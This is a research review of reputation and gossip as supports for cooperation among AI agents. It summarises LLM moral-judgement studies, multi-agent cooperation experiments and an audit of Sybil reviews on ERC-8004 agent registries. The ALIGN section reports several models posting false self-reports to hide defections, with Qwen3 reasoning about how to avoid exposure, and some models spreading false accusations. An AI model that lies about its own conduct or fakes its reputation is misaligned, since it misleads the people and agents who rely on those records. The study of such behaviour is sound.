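These experiments measured people, so any conclusion about AI agents is an inference. Some of the cooperation probably came from ordinary decency. Players in Feinberg and colleagues' study contributed nearly half their points in the first round of the basic version, when nobody could report them. A purely self-interested agent would have contributed nothing. The increase that came with notes and exclusion is a better guide to what reputations do, though part of that increase may depend on embarrassment or a wish to belong.

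Identity is the biggest difference between these players and AI agents. The experimenters gave each player a letter as a permanent name, so a player excluded for one round came back under the same name. When people had a second name that nobody would recognise later, they contributed less. An operator can retire an agent with bad ratings and launch a copy with a clean record, or put a cheaper model behind a well-rated name. Unless a registry prevents this, exclusion should deter agents less than it deterred the students, and a long record may be a poor guide to an agent's future behaviour.

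Agents can report every deal with almost no effort, and to everyone rather than to the three people a player meets next, so more cheats should get a bad report. But false reports become just as easy to make. Most people told the truth when they had no reason to lie, perhaps because they dislike lying or fear getting caught. An agent instructed to maximise its owner's profit may not show the same restraint. People also found several agreeing reports reassuring because they came from different people, whereas ten reports about a translator might all come from copies of the same agent.

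The trust that remained after gossip ended might not carry over to AI agents either. Players remembered how their earlier groups had behaved, but an agent that starts each job with no memory of the last one can't draw on such experience unless its operator stores it.

If people blame justified refusals because they can't keep track of who deserved what, agents could do better, since an agent that reads an entire registry could apply standing or another rule that takes context into account. But access to the facts may not be enough. The students in 2007 had a player's complete record on the screen, and a two-word insult still changed many of their decisions.

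## How do language models judge others?

Even after reading a whole registry, an AI agent has to decide whether the recorded acts were good or bad. Language models have no explicit rule for this, so researchers have to infer one from the models' verdicts. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) did this for 21 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek R1. Newer models have since replaced all 21, so the results describe an earlier generation.

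### From verdicts to a rule

Each prompt described a donation game in everyday terms, with a donor and a recipient. The model was told that it had earlier formed a good or bad opinion of the recipient. The donor then helped or refused, and the model had to call the donor "good" or "bad". For example, Alice might refuse to give Omar money he needs to eat. Pires and colleagues combined five wordings, 240 ordered pairs of names, nine settings, two actions and two prior opinions, which makes 43,200 prompts.

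That gives 10,800 prompts for each of four situations, in which the donor either helps or refuses a recipient who is either good or bad. The percentages of "good" verdicts in the four situations describe the model's rule. Image scoring would produce 100%, 0%, 100% and 0%, in the order of the table below. The last two percentages, which are for bad recipients, are the model's coordinates in a square whose corners are image scoring, simple standing, stern judging and shunning.

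| Model | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 0% | 96% | 14% | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 20% | 100% | 69% | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 2% | 27% | 83% | Stern judging |
| Gemma 2 27B | 96% | 0% | 46% | 1% | Between image scoring and shunning |
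| Grok 2 | 100% | 0% | 72% | 51% | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 100% | 85% | 100% | 84% | Almost everyone is good |

The models mostly agreed about good recipients. Nineteen of the 21 always approved of helping them, and all but Llama 2 7B condemned at least three-quarters of refusals to help them. The models disagreed widely about bad recipients. Approval ranged from 27% to 100% for helping them and from 1% to 84% for refusing to help them.

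In most model families, newer and larger versions moved from image scoring towards simple standing. Approval of refusals to help a recipient with a bad reputation rose from 31% in GPT-3.5 Turbo to 69% in GPT-4o, and from 14% in Claude 3.5 Haiku to 62% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The newer versions approved many refusals of the kind that people in Milinski's experiments tended to blame. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is less reliable because the model often gave no verdict, especially when the donor had refused, and Pires and colleagues excluded those answers.

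### How much cooperation would these rules support?

Pires and colleagues then simulated 100 players who all judged one another by a single model's rule. Each player always helped, never helped, or helped only those with a good reputation. Players tended to copy others who earned more, and occasionally switched strategy at random. They failed to help 1% of the time when they intended to, and misremembered 1% of the reputations they assigned. The cooperation index is the share of donors who help, averaged over the long run.

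When reputations were public and the benefit of helping was five times its cost, the index was about 0.96 near stern judging, 0.75 near simple standing, 0.51 near image scoring and 0.24 near shunning. Most of the 21 models fell between image scoring and simple standing, so roughly half to three-quarters of donors would help under their rules. Only Llama 3.3 70B came close to the maximum.

The stability conditions for public reputations help explain this. With b = 5 and c = 1, a donor benefits from refusing a bad recipient only if helping would raise the donor's chance of a good reputation by less than 20 percentage points. Under GPT-4o's rule, helping a bad recipient raises that chance by 31 points, so donors do better to help bad recipients too, as under image scoring. Only Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 satisfy both conditions. Grok 2 narrowly misses, but its rule still supported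 a lot of cooperation in the simulation. Pires and colleagues also attribute GPT-4o's poor result to its approval of a fifth of refusals to help good recipients.

The ranking reversed when players kept private opinions and didn't gossip. Llama 3.3 70B's rule went from best to worst and produced almost no cooperation, because stern judging turns every disagreement about a recipient into a disagreement about the donor. Claude 3.5 Haiku's rule, which mostly ignores the recipient, supported moderate cooperation in both cases. The move away from image scoring would therefore help in a marketplace with a registry that everyone trusts, but do harm where agents rely on their own notes.

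Pires and colleagues set the models to give their most likely answer, so 69% is the share of descriptions that GPT-4o approved. The simulation instead treats each percentage as the chance of approving any given description. Two clients who give GPT-4o the same description, including the same opinion of the recipient, should usually get the same verdict, so they may disagree less than the simulated players did.

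Clients may disagree more when they use different models, a case that Pires and colleagues didn't simulate. Suppose two clients both know that a translator refused to help an agent with a bad reputation. Llama 3.3 70B approved 83% of such refusals and Claude 3.5 Haiku approved 14%, so clients using these two models would reach opposite verdicts at least 69% of the time. A registry that records only what happened wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the clients would also have to share a verdict or a rule for reaching one.

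### Names, prestige and circumstances

The verdicts also depended on details that the theory ignores. On average across the 21 models, a woman who refused to help a man was more likely to be called good than a man who refused to help a woman. Names from different parts of the world also changed the verdicts, especially when the donor's and recipient's names came from different regions. The largest of these differences were almost 10%.

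Circumstances mattered more. Models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient when the prompt described a concrete need and stated the costs and benefits than when the request was vague. Some of this difference is reasonable, since refusing someone money for food seems worse than refusing an unspecified favour. But it also lets whoever writes the report influence the verdict by choosing which details to include.

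Tests of newer models give mixed results on gender bias. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026 whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), GPT-5.5 averaged 6.1 for abusing a man and 1.0 for abusing a woman. Three models showed no difference, but two of them always answered 1 and the third always answered 7. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (2026) also found that changing only the gender or pronoun in a sentence shifted models' judgements of fairness.

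Names seem to matter much less in ordinary decisions such as hiring and lending. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) found that changing names and other demographic details reversed 2.2% of decisions by 11 models, while trivial rewording reversed roughly 5%. Changing the prestige of a source reversed 5.8% of decisions overall and 22.6% of those in finance. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests in which only the applicant's name varied. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a statistically significant effect after they corrected for the number of tests. However, the models nearly always recognised an openly designed audit, so they might behave differently when they don't suspect a test.

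AI agents have operators, brands and credentials, though no gender. If the effect of prestige carries over to them, a complaint from a well-known company could damage a translator's reputation more than the same complaint from an unknown one.

### Changing the verdicts with instructions

Pires and colleagues also tested whether adding any of four one-sentence instructions to the prompt could change a model's rule. One asked the model to consider what it would have done in the donor's place, and another what would happen to cooperation if everyone judged as it did. A third asked the model to consider whether its verdict clearly rewarded cooperation and discouraged refusal. In the last, they told the model that its verdict could affect other people's choices and that the goal was to maximise cooperation.

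The table shows the share of "good" verdicts on donors who met a bad recipient. The first number in each pair is for donors who helped, and the second is for donors who refused.

| Instruction | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Phi-4 | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% / 70% | 100% / 53% | 61% / 1% | 100% / 21% |
| Imagine being the donor | 61% / 68% | 100% / 84% | 31% / 0% | 100% / 14% |
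| Imagine everyone judging this way | 47% / 43% | 100% / 47% | 1% / 0% | 100% / 15% |
| Reward cooperation, discourage refusal | 64% / 30% | 100% / 37% | 32% / 0% | 100% / 15% |
| Maximise cooperation | 87% / 44% | 100% / 48% | 83% / 0% | 100% / 15% |

The two instructions that mentioned a goal had the most consistent effects. Asking models to reward cooperation made them judge refusals more harshly, and asking them to maximise cooperation moved them towards image scoring. The effects of the other two instructions varied by model. When Llama 3.1 8B was told to imagine everyone judging as it did, it condemned almost everybody, and its approval of donors who helped *good* recipients fell from 85% to 2%.

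Asking a model to maximize cooperation can backfire. Gemini 1.5 Pro's original rule met the stability conditions for public reputations. After the instruction, helping a bad recipient raised a donor's chance of a good verdict by 43 percentage points, so donors benefited from helping cheats and the rule was no longer stable. The same instruction could be useful where reputations are private, because rules close to image scoring are most robust there.

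Instructions also change how newer models themselves act. *Exploit or conform?* (Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2026) tested three recent open models in the Snowdrift game, where each player wants the other to pay for something that benefits both. When the prompt mentioned only how many people in the community approved of cooperating, the models generally cooperated less as approval rose, as if they expected the other player to pay. When the prompt also asked them to weigh money against conformity and consistency, they generally cooperated more as approval rose.

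A more predictable approach is to have the model report the facts and let a fixed program reach the verdict. When Basu and Chakraborty tried this with nine models, seven reversed their decisions less often in response to irrelevant changes to names, prestige or wording. But GPT-5.2's reversals rose from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because it extracted the facts inconsistently. In a registry, the model would record only whether the donor had helped, and the program would look up the recipient's standing and apply the assessment rule the designers had chosen.

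### When three agents work together

Judging an agent is harder when it deals with several others at once. If three agents share a project and one has a bad record, another can't withhold effort from that agent without also letting down the honest partner. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public goods game in which each of three players may pay 1 into a pot that is multiplied by R.

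Wei and colleagues checked all 262,144 combinations of an assessment rule and a policy for when to contribute. The best 128 kept payoffs above 90% of the maximum and remained stable when R was only 1.1. All 128 follow a principle the paper calls "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both partners are good, but if exactly one partner is bad, a good player withholds its contribution and keeps its good reputation.

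Contributing to a group with one honest and one bad partner would reward the free rider, though refusing seems harsh on the honest partner. With R = 1.5, a defector with two contributing partners earns 1, while players in a group where everyone contributes earn 0.5 each. What happens when both partners are bad matters much less, because such groups are rare as long as players stop free riders early. In twelve of the 128 combinations, players in bad standing can no longer recover if good reputations become too rare, and almost everyone keeps a bad reputation.

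Between September and December 2025, Wei and colleagues asked GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge players in this game. The models judged each combination of the player's reputation, its partners' reputations and its action 50 times. In the main prompts, the researchers called the actions X and Y so that the word "cooperate" wouldn't influence the answer. A basic prompt gave only the situation. A second added the features shared by the leading eight rules for two players. A third stated that the aim was to sustain cooperation and deter free riding, and that withholding could be a legitimate punishment.

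With the basic prompt, both models came close to image scoring: they approved of contributions and disapproved of refusals in almost every case. The two longer prompts made them more willing to approve of refusals, mainly when both partners were bad. When exactly one partner was bad, they approved of a good player's refusal in only a minority of runs. The models seem to have extended the two-player principle to groups by approving of refusal when everyone else is bad, but the theory requires players to refuse when even one partner is bad.

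Wei and colleagues conclude that cooperation based on these verdicts would be vulnerable to free riders. But they didn't simulate a population that used the verdicts, and they mention an earlier model in which image scoring sustained cooperation among three players who contributed only when both partners were good. Repeating a question fifty times shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether rewording the question would change the answer, although using the words "cooperate" and "defect" produced a similar pattern.

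Newer models have replaced GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro too, and a later test found models too harsh rather than too lenient. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) compared how six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and 871 people thought observers would react to 450 breaches of everyday norms, such as taking credit for a coworker's work. The models predicted more gossip and confrontation than people did. Their predictions were least accurate when the observers were strangers, who people mostly expected to do nothing. This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, because a model can predict that others will punish wrongdoing and still disapprove of a particular refusal to cooperate. But it suggests that agents built on such models might spread bad reports where people would keep quiet.

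Newer models also struggle to use the context that standing rules depend on. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, records of their partners' past behaviour in four games. The models scored 0.32 when they saw only their partners' own past games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The score fell to 0.23 when they also saw the earlier games of their partners' opponents, which could show that a defection was justified.

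## Do language-model agents cooperate when they share reputations?

In other experiments, language-model agents cooperated in nearly every deal once they could learn how others had behaved, so reputations may be more useful to them than those low scores suggest. The experiments use different games, models, instructions and forms of reputation, which makes their results hard to compare directly.

In an early test, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) found that cooperation could emerge among language models playing the donation game over several generations, though it depended on favourable starting conditions. Tewolde and colleagues point out that each model played only against copies of itself. The game also had a fixed end, and Zhu and colleagues object that self-interested agents have no reason to cooperate in such a game. They designed their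 own system, ALIGN, to test agents in a game where cooperating could benefit a self-interested agent.

### Nine agents and a public log

ALIGN's main experiment is a donation game among nine agents with b = 5 and c = 1, as in the running example, and γ = 0.99. Each game lasts 36 rounds, one for each pair of agents, with one donation decision per round. Each agent therefore meets every other agent once and acts as donor only four times.

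Zhu and colleagues told the agents that they were self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and that the game would continue indefinitely. After each decision, the recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaining or critical) and wrote a short message about the donor in a permanent public log. Later donors could read the whole log and their own notes. They also got hints on how to check whether a strategy was an equilibrium.

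Zhu and colleagues tested eight models, with five runs for each. The table shows how often donors helped. The last column gives the results when agents knew which round would be final.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 | Gossip, known end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
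| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |
| Average | 6% | 86% | 66% | 32% | 19% |

Without gossip, six of the eight models never cooperated, as the theory predicts for agents whose actions stay private. Gossip raised cooperation in all eight. The averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3 combine very different runs, some of which must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none. This is plausible because universal cooperation and universal defection are both equilibria of the game.

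The last two columns show whether agents cooperate because it benefits them. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium only if γ is at least 0.2 and nobody knows when the game will end. DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini cooperated at γ = 0.5, but almost never at γ = 0.1 or when the end was known. GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost always when others could gossip about it, even when gossip couldn't make cooperation worthwhile.

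Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate even when cooperation is unprofitable. DeepSeek is the cleanest comparison because the same model ran with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on cut unprofitable cooperation at γ = 0.1 from 27% to zero. But Kimi K2, which Zhu and colleagues class as a reasoning model, still cooperated half the time at that value.

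Some of the agents' explanations contain reasoning errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite defected and wrote that nothing in the game could reward or punish it later, although the recipient was about to post a public message. DeepSeek, with thinking on, compared the 1 unit it would save by defecting with the help it would later lose.

### From donations to sales

Zhu and colleagues also tested a market closer to the translator example. Six sellers chose between high quality, which cost them 1 to produce, and low quality, which cost nothing. Six buyers could pay 3 for a customised product, pay 1 for a standard one or refuse to buy. A customised product was a good deal only if its quality was high. Buyers could post reviews of sellers.

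With thinking on, DeepSeek sellers chose high quality 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them, and DeepSeek buyers' purchases of customised products rose from 8% to 95%. Reviews had less effect on Kimi K2. Its sellers also chose high quality 99% of the time, but its buyers bought the customised product in only 38% of cases. GPT-4o Mini was one of the most cooperative donors in the donation game, but as a seller it produced high quality only 13% of the time even with reviews. A model's behaviour in the donation game therefore poorly predicts its behaviour as a seller.

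Gossip also did not help some models in a repeated version of the trust game. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Kimi K2 invested nothing when they could read and write gossip. DeepSeek with thinking turned on, however, invested 70% of its resources with gossip and nothing without it.

### Do the messages need words?

Most theoretical models reduce a report to a single mark, good or bad. To test whether ALIGN's agents needed more than that, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or a 0. In one version they told all the agents that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning, and in another they didn't define the numbers. In a separate test they kept the written messages but also let donors publish their own accounts, true or false, of what they had done. The last column gives the share of these accounts that were true.

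| Model | Written messages | Marks with an agreed meaning | Marks without one | Donors also report | True donor reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% | 88% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% | 90% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% | 15% |
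| Kimi K2 | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% | 97% |
| Average | 86% | 77% | 43% | 58% | 71% |

Agreeing on what the marks meant raised average cooperation from 43% to 77%, while written messages added only another 9 points. When the meaning was open, o4-mini defected because it reasoned that it couldn't rely on anyone to reward a good mark.

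Zhu and colleagues conclude that marks can't fully replace written gossip, because four models cooperated less with marks even when every agent knew what the marks meant. But the evidence is weak. The difference for each of those models is small compared with the variation between runs, and the other four models cooperated as much or slightly more with marks. A registry that uses simple scores might therefore sustain almost as much cooperation as written gossip, if every agent reads the scores the same way.

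Agents' written messages can also be wrong. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had just defected. Qwen3 falsely accused a donor that had helped and urged others not to cooperate with it. In a two-way version of the game, where both partners decide at once whether to help each other, models used a negative tone for only about two in five defections. But a neutral message can still state that someone defected, so tone alone doesn't show how many defections went unreported.

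### Donors who speak for themselves

The models diverged when donors reported on their own actions. DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini kept cooperating and almost always told the truth. Llama 4 Maverick, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 mostly stopped cooperating, and many of their reports were false. Qwen3 never helped anyone, so all of its false reports, 64% of what it reported, were attempts to hide a defection.

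In one of these games, Qwen3 reasoned that nobody had a history in the first round, so it couldn't be punished for defecting. It predicted that the recipient would expose it but that later readers might not know whom to believe. This was a poor plan, because every model that frequently lied earned far less than it had when only recipients could report.

Most of the models still cooperated, which Zhu and colleagues take as a sign that ALIGN is robust. But average cooperation fell from 86% to 58%, even though recipients could report exactly as before. The false reports may have made the log harder to trust, or the chance to lie may have led donors to defect. The experiment doesn't separate these effects, but either would be a reason for a registry to keep an agent's claims about itself separate from its clients' reports.

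### When agents choose their partners

ALIGN assigns partners at random. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which agents instead choose whom they are willing to deal with again. Its 20 agents all run on GPT-4o Mini. Some start out preferring the common good and others their own gain.

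After each meeting, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, with a score from −1 to 1. It also updates an assessment of itself, based on how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to keep the partner as a contact. If the meeting left it pleased or displeased, it can tell others its opinion of the partner. Agents that hear this gossip revise their own assessments of the partner, and they may drop the partner as a contact if they had already met it.

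Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three scenarios:

- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both agents earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and its partner nothing.
- **Energy saving:** agents decide whether to join a voluntary programme that benefits everyone but inconveniences those who take part, much like the one in the Californian field experiment.
- **Investment:** one agent offers to share the proceeds of an investment, which doubles in value, and can then break the agreement.

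They also ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table gives cooperation rates over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's Dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip but no reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

The full system worked very well, but agents did almost as well when they judged others solely from their own meetings, and gossip added only 2 to 4 points. In a group of 20, agents can get to know many of the others directly and avoid anyone who has treated them badly. RepuNet is therefore good evidence that keeping notes and choosing partners help cooperation, but weak evidence that sharing reputations does. Ren and colleagues didn't test the self-assessments separately, so some of the cooperation may also have come from agents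 thinking about how they appeared to others.

Over time, cooperative agents formed tight clusters and left defectors with few contacts. This fits the theory that even simple reputations can sustain cooperation when agents choose whom they deal with.

Ren and colleagues also found that about 90% of gossip in the energy scenario was positive, and that agents with better reputations were discussed more often. They contrast this with people, who tend to share bad news, as the players in Feinberg and colleagues' experiment did. However, about 85% of RepuNet's agents had joined the programme by the end, so most had done something worth praising. The 90% figure therefore doesn't show that agents avoided discussing those who hadn't joined.

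### Six models and a bare history

Tewolde and colleagues gave agents much less help in their benchmark, CoopEval, which mixes six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. Agents change partners every round and see a list of what their new partner did in the previous three rounds. The list contains no comments or ratings, and the actions have neutral names such as A0 and A1. After each round, the agents expect another with a probability of 0.8.

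The benchmark's four games are the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a version of the trust game in which both players decide at the same time, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5, and whoever names the lower price gains at the other's expense.

Tewolde and colleagues compared reputations with three other ways of supporting cooperation. With repetition, the same players meet many times. With mediation, players can let a go-between move for them, and it might cooperate only if every player has done so. With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

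| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, partner's own games | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Reputation, deeper histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
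| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The average of 0.32 combines very different results. Reputations helped a lot in the trust game but not at all in the traveller's dilemma. First-round defections may be part of the reason. In the traveller's dilemma and the public goods game, all the models except the two Gemini versions defected in at least half of their first moves, before anyone had a record, so many agents began with bad histories.

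Contracts and mediation can make cooperation worthwhile within a single meeting, so agents don't need to trust a record or expect to meet many more times. But someone has to enforce the contract or run the mediator, and that isn't always possible among strangers.

The deeper histories also included the past games of a partner's earlier partners. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this extra information did more harm than good, but their follow-up tests in the Prisoner's Dilemma weaken that conclusion. When histories covered two rounds instead of three, agents scored 0.54 with deeper histories and 0.49 with simple ones. With four rounds, the scores were almost equal. The safest reading is that these models gained little from information that should have helped them.

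### Less help for those who had just helped

Tewolde and colleagues found that the models cooperated less with agents that had cooperated in the previous round than with agents that had no history, which is close to the opposite of indirect reciprocity. The models did punish recent defectors, defecting against them 80% to 100% of the time.

Timing could explain part of this result. Agents lacked a history only in the first round, before any had been cheated. By the time a model met a recent cooperator, it might have met several defectors and become less likely to cooperate with anyone. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a good record itself reduced cooperation. A fairer test would compare how models treat newcomers and known cooperators in the same round.

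The reasons the models gave for their decisions suggest they weren't practising indirect reciprocity. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify those reasons. Under the reputation mechanisms, the models mentioned uncertainty about what other players would do in 58% of decisions, but never mentioned answering kindness with kindness. They occasionally mentioned it when the same players met repeatedly.

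### Why the results differ

Part of the gap between ALIGN's 86% and CoopEval's 0.32 comes from comparing different games. Both tested a two-way dilemma in which partners decide at the same time. In that game, agents cooperated in 65% of decisions in ALIGN, on average across the eight models, and 41% in CoopEval. The CoopEval figure is its Prisoner's Dilemma score, which equals the cooperation rate because each act of cooperation adds the same amount to total payoffs. The remaining gap is 24 points, although the models and payoffs still differ.

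ALIGN's agents had much more to lose by defecting than CoopEval's did. At γ = 0.99, a donor in ALIGN that defects saves 1 but gives up future gains worth about 200 if nobody helps it again. In CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator gains 1 but loses 4 in later rounds, or about 2 if others punish it only while the defection stays on record.

Zhu and colleagues varied γ alone. At γ = 0.5, a defecting donor loses three times what it saves, which is close to the stakes in CoopEval. Cooperation in the one-way game still averaged 66%. That is well below 86%, so future payoffs do affect cooperation, but modest stakes alone don't reduce it to CoopEval's level.

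Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round and got the opposite result. With simple histories, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 54% to 32% as that chance rose from 0.7 to 0.9. A longer future should make cooperation more attractive, so something else was limiting it. Helping also had a higher return in ALIGN, where it produced five times what the helper gave up, compared with twice in CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma. Neither set of experiments varied that ratio.

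CoopEval gives agents accurate histories but doesn't tell them which acts the group considers good. ALIGN's tests suggest that this could matter a great deal, since cooperation halved when marks had no agreed meaning. CoopEval's agents were slightly better off than agents given such marks, because they could work out from the payoffs which action helped their partner. Written comments seem less important, because ALIGN's agents did nearly as well with marks that everyone understood as with comments. But ALIGN's tests isolate these effects only in its own setup, and CoopEval didn't test labels or comments.

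ALIGN's agents received hints about equilibrium reasoning and wrote reflections that they could read later. When Zhu and colleagues removed the hints, average cooperation fell only from 86% to 83% in the donation game and from 65% to 56% in the two-way game. When they removed reflection, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 stopped cooperating altogether, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's cooperation rose from 60% to 98%.

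Other parts of the instructions may matter more. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time in ALIGN's two-way game without any gossip, but only 9% of the time in RepuNet's Prisoner's Dilemma without reputations or gossip. The two studies used different payoffs, agent personalities and measures of cooperation, and RepuNet's figure covers only the final rounds. Even so, the set-up can change one model's behaviour as much as a reputation system does. ALIGN also called its actions "cooperate" and "defect" and told every agent to be far-sighted, and no ablation removed either feature.

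ALIGN and RepuNet each filled a group with copies of one model, while CoopEval mixed six models. Copies have an advantage in cooperating because an argument that persuades one agent to cooperate will probably persuade the others too. If nobody defects, the agents never have to decide whether a refusal to cooperate was justified.

In a mixed group, some models defect early. An honest agent that refuses to help them can damage its own record, as under image scoring. Tewolde and colleagues note that a few uncooperative agents could therefore disrupt cooperation throughout the group.

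The experiments provide some evidence that the mix of models matters. In a simulation of repetition where users gradually switched to the models that earned more, the average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99. The same simulation wasn't possible for reputations, because agents met many partners and the results couldn't be broken down into contests between particular models. The experiments therefore didn't test how mixing models affects shared reputations, although an open marketplace would almost certainly contain such a mix.

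## How easily can an agent's score be faked?

In the experiments so far, researchers decided who could report and gave each agent one fixed identity. CoopEval's histories were always accurate, and in ALIGN only someone who had taken part in a deal could lie about it. Public registries don't restrict who can report or hold each agent to one identity. On registries that follow the ERC-8004 standard, one person can pose as any number of reviewers, and a false rating typically costs less than six cents.

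### What the registries record

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for identifying and rating AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that no single company controls. Its identity registry gives each agent a number and can link to a file describing the agent's services. Its reputation registry stores feedback about agents. Both opened on Ethereum on January 29, 2026, and on BNB Smart Chain and Base a few days later. The standard also provides for a registry of independent checks on agents' work, but in mid-May 2026 it wasn't yet running on these blockchains.

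A feedback record contains the agent's number, the reviewer's account, a value, and two optional labels for what the value measures, such as "uptime". Reviewers can attach a file with proof of payment, but they don't have to. Anyone except an agent's registered owner and operators can rate it, even if they have never dealt with it.

An earlier draft of *ERC-8004*, from August 2025 (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), was stricter. It required the rated agent to authorise each client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's job. That would have kept out strangers with a grudge, but an agent could still have authorised fake clients invented by its operator.

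The registry doesn't enforce a scale either. Some reviewers score agents from 0 to 100, others score them from 0 to 5, and others record a yes or no or the agent's revenue in dollars. On Ethereum, reviewers used both the 5-point and the 100-point scale under the same label, "review". A translator with one rating of 5 out of 5 and another of 95 out of 100 would average 50, although both clients had honestly rated it highly.

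### Who wrote the feedback?

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines every feedback record on the three blockchains up to May 13, 2026, more than 150,000 in all. It looks for evidence that each reviewer had dealt with the agent they reviewed, and for signs of a Sybil attack, in which one operator controls several reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
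|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Records without evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Records from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing flagged records | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A review without evidence may still be genuine, because honest clients may not bother to attach any. Xiong and colleagues therefore checked whether reviewers on Base had ever made the kind of digital-dollar payment that agents there commonly use. Only 6.2% had, and they wrote 5.1% of the feedback. Some of the others may have paid in another currency or from another account, but it is unlikely that most did.

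The flagged shares come from a test of where reviewers got their money. Every transaction on these blockchains costs a small fee in the blockchain's own currency, so a new account usually needs someone to send it that currency before it can post a review. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's account to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. They flagged reviewers whose trails led back to the same source, including across blockchains.

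Honest reviewers can share a funding source too. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay many customers from the same account, so two strangers who use the same exchange could look like one operator. A platform that gives new users a little currency could have the same effect. Xiong and colleagues don't count smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as shared funders, but they describe no exception for exchanges and don't estimate how many honest reviewers the test flags. The test can also miss operators who fund each account from a different source.

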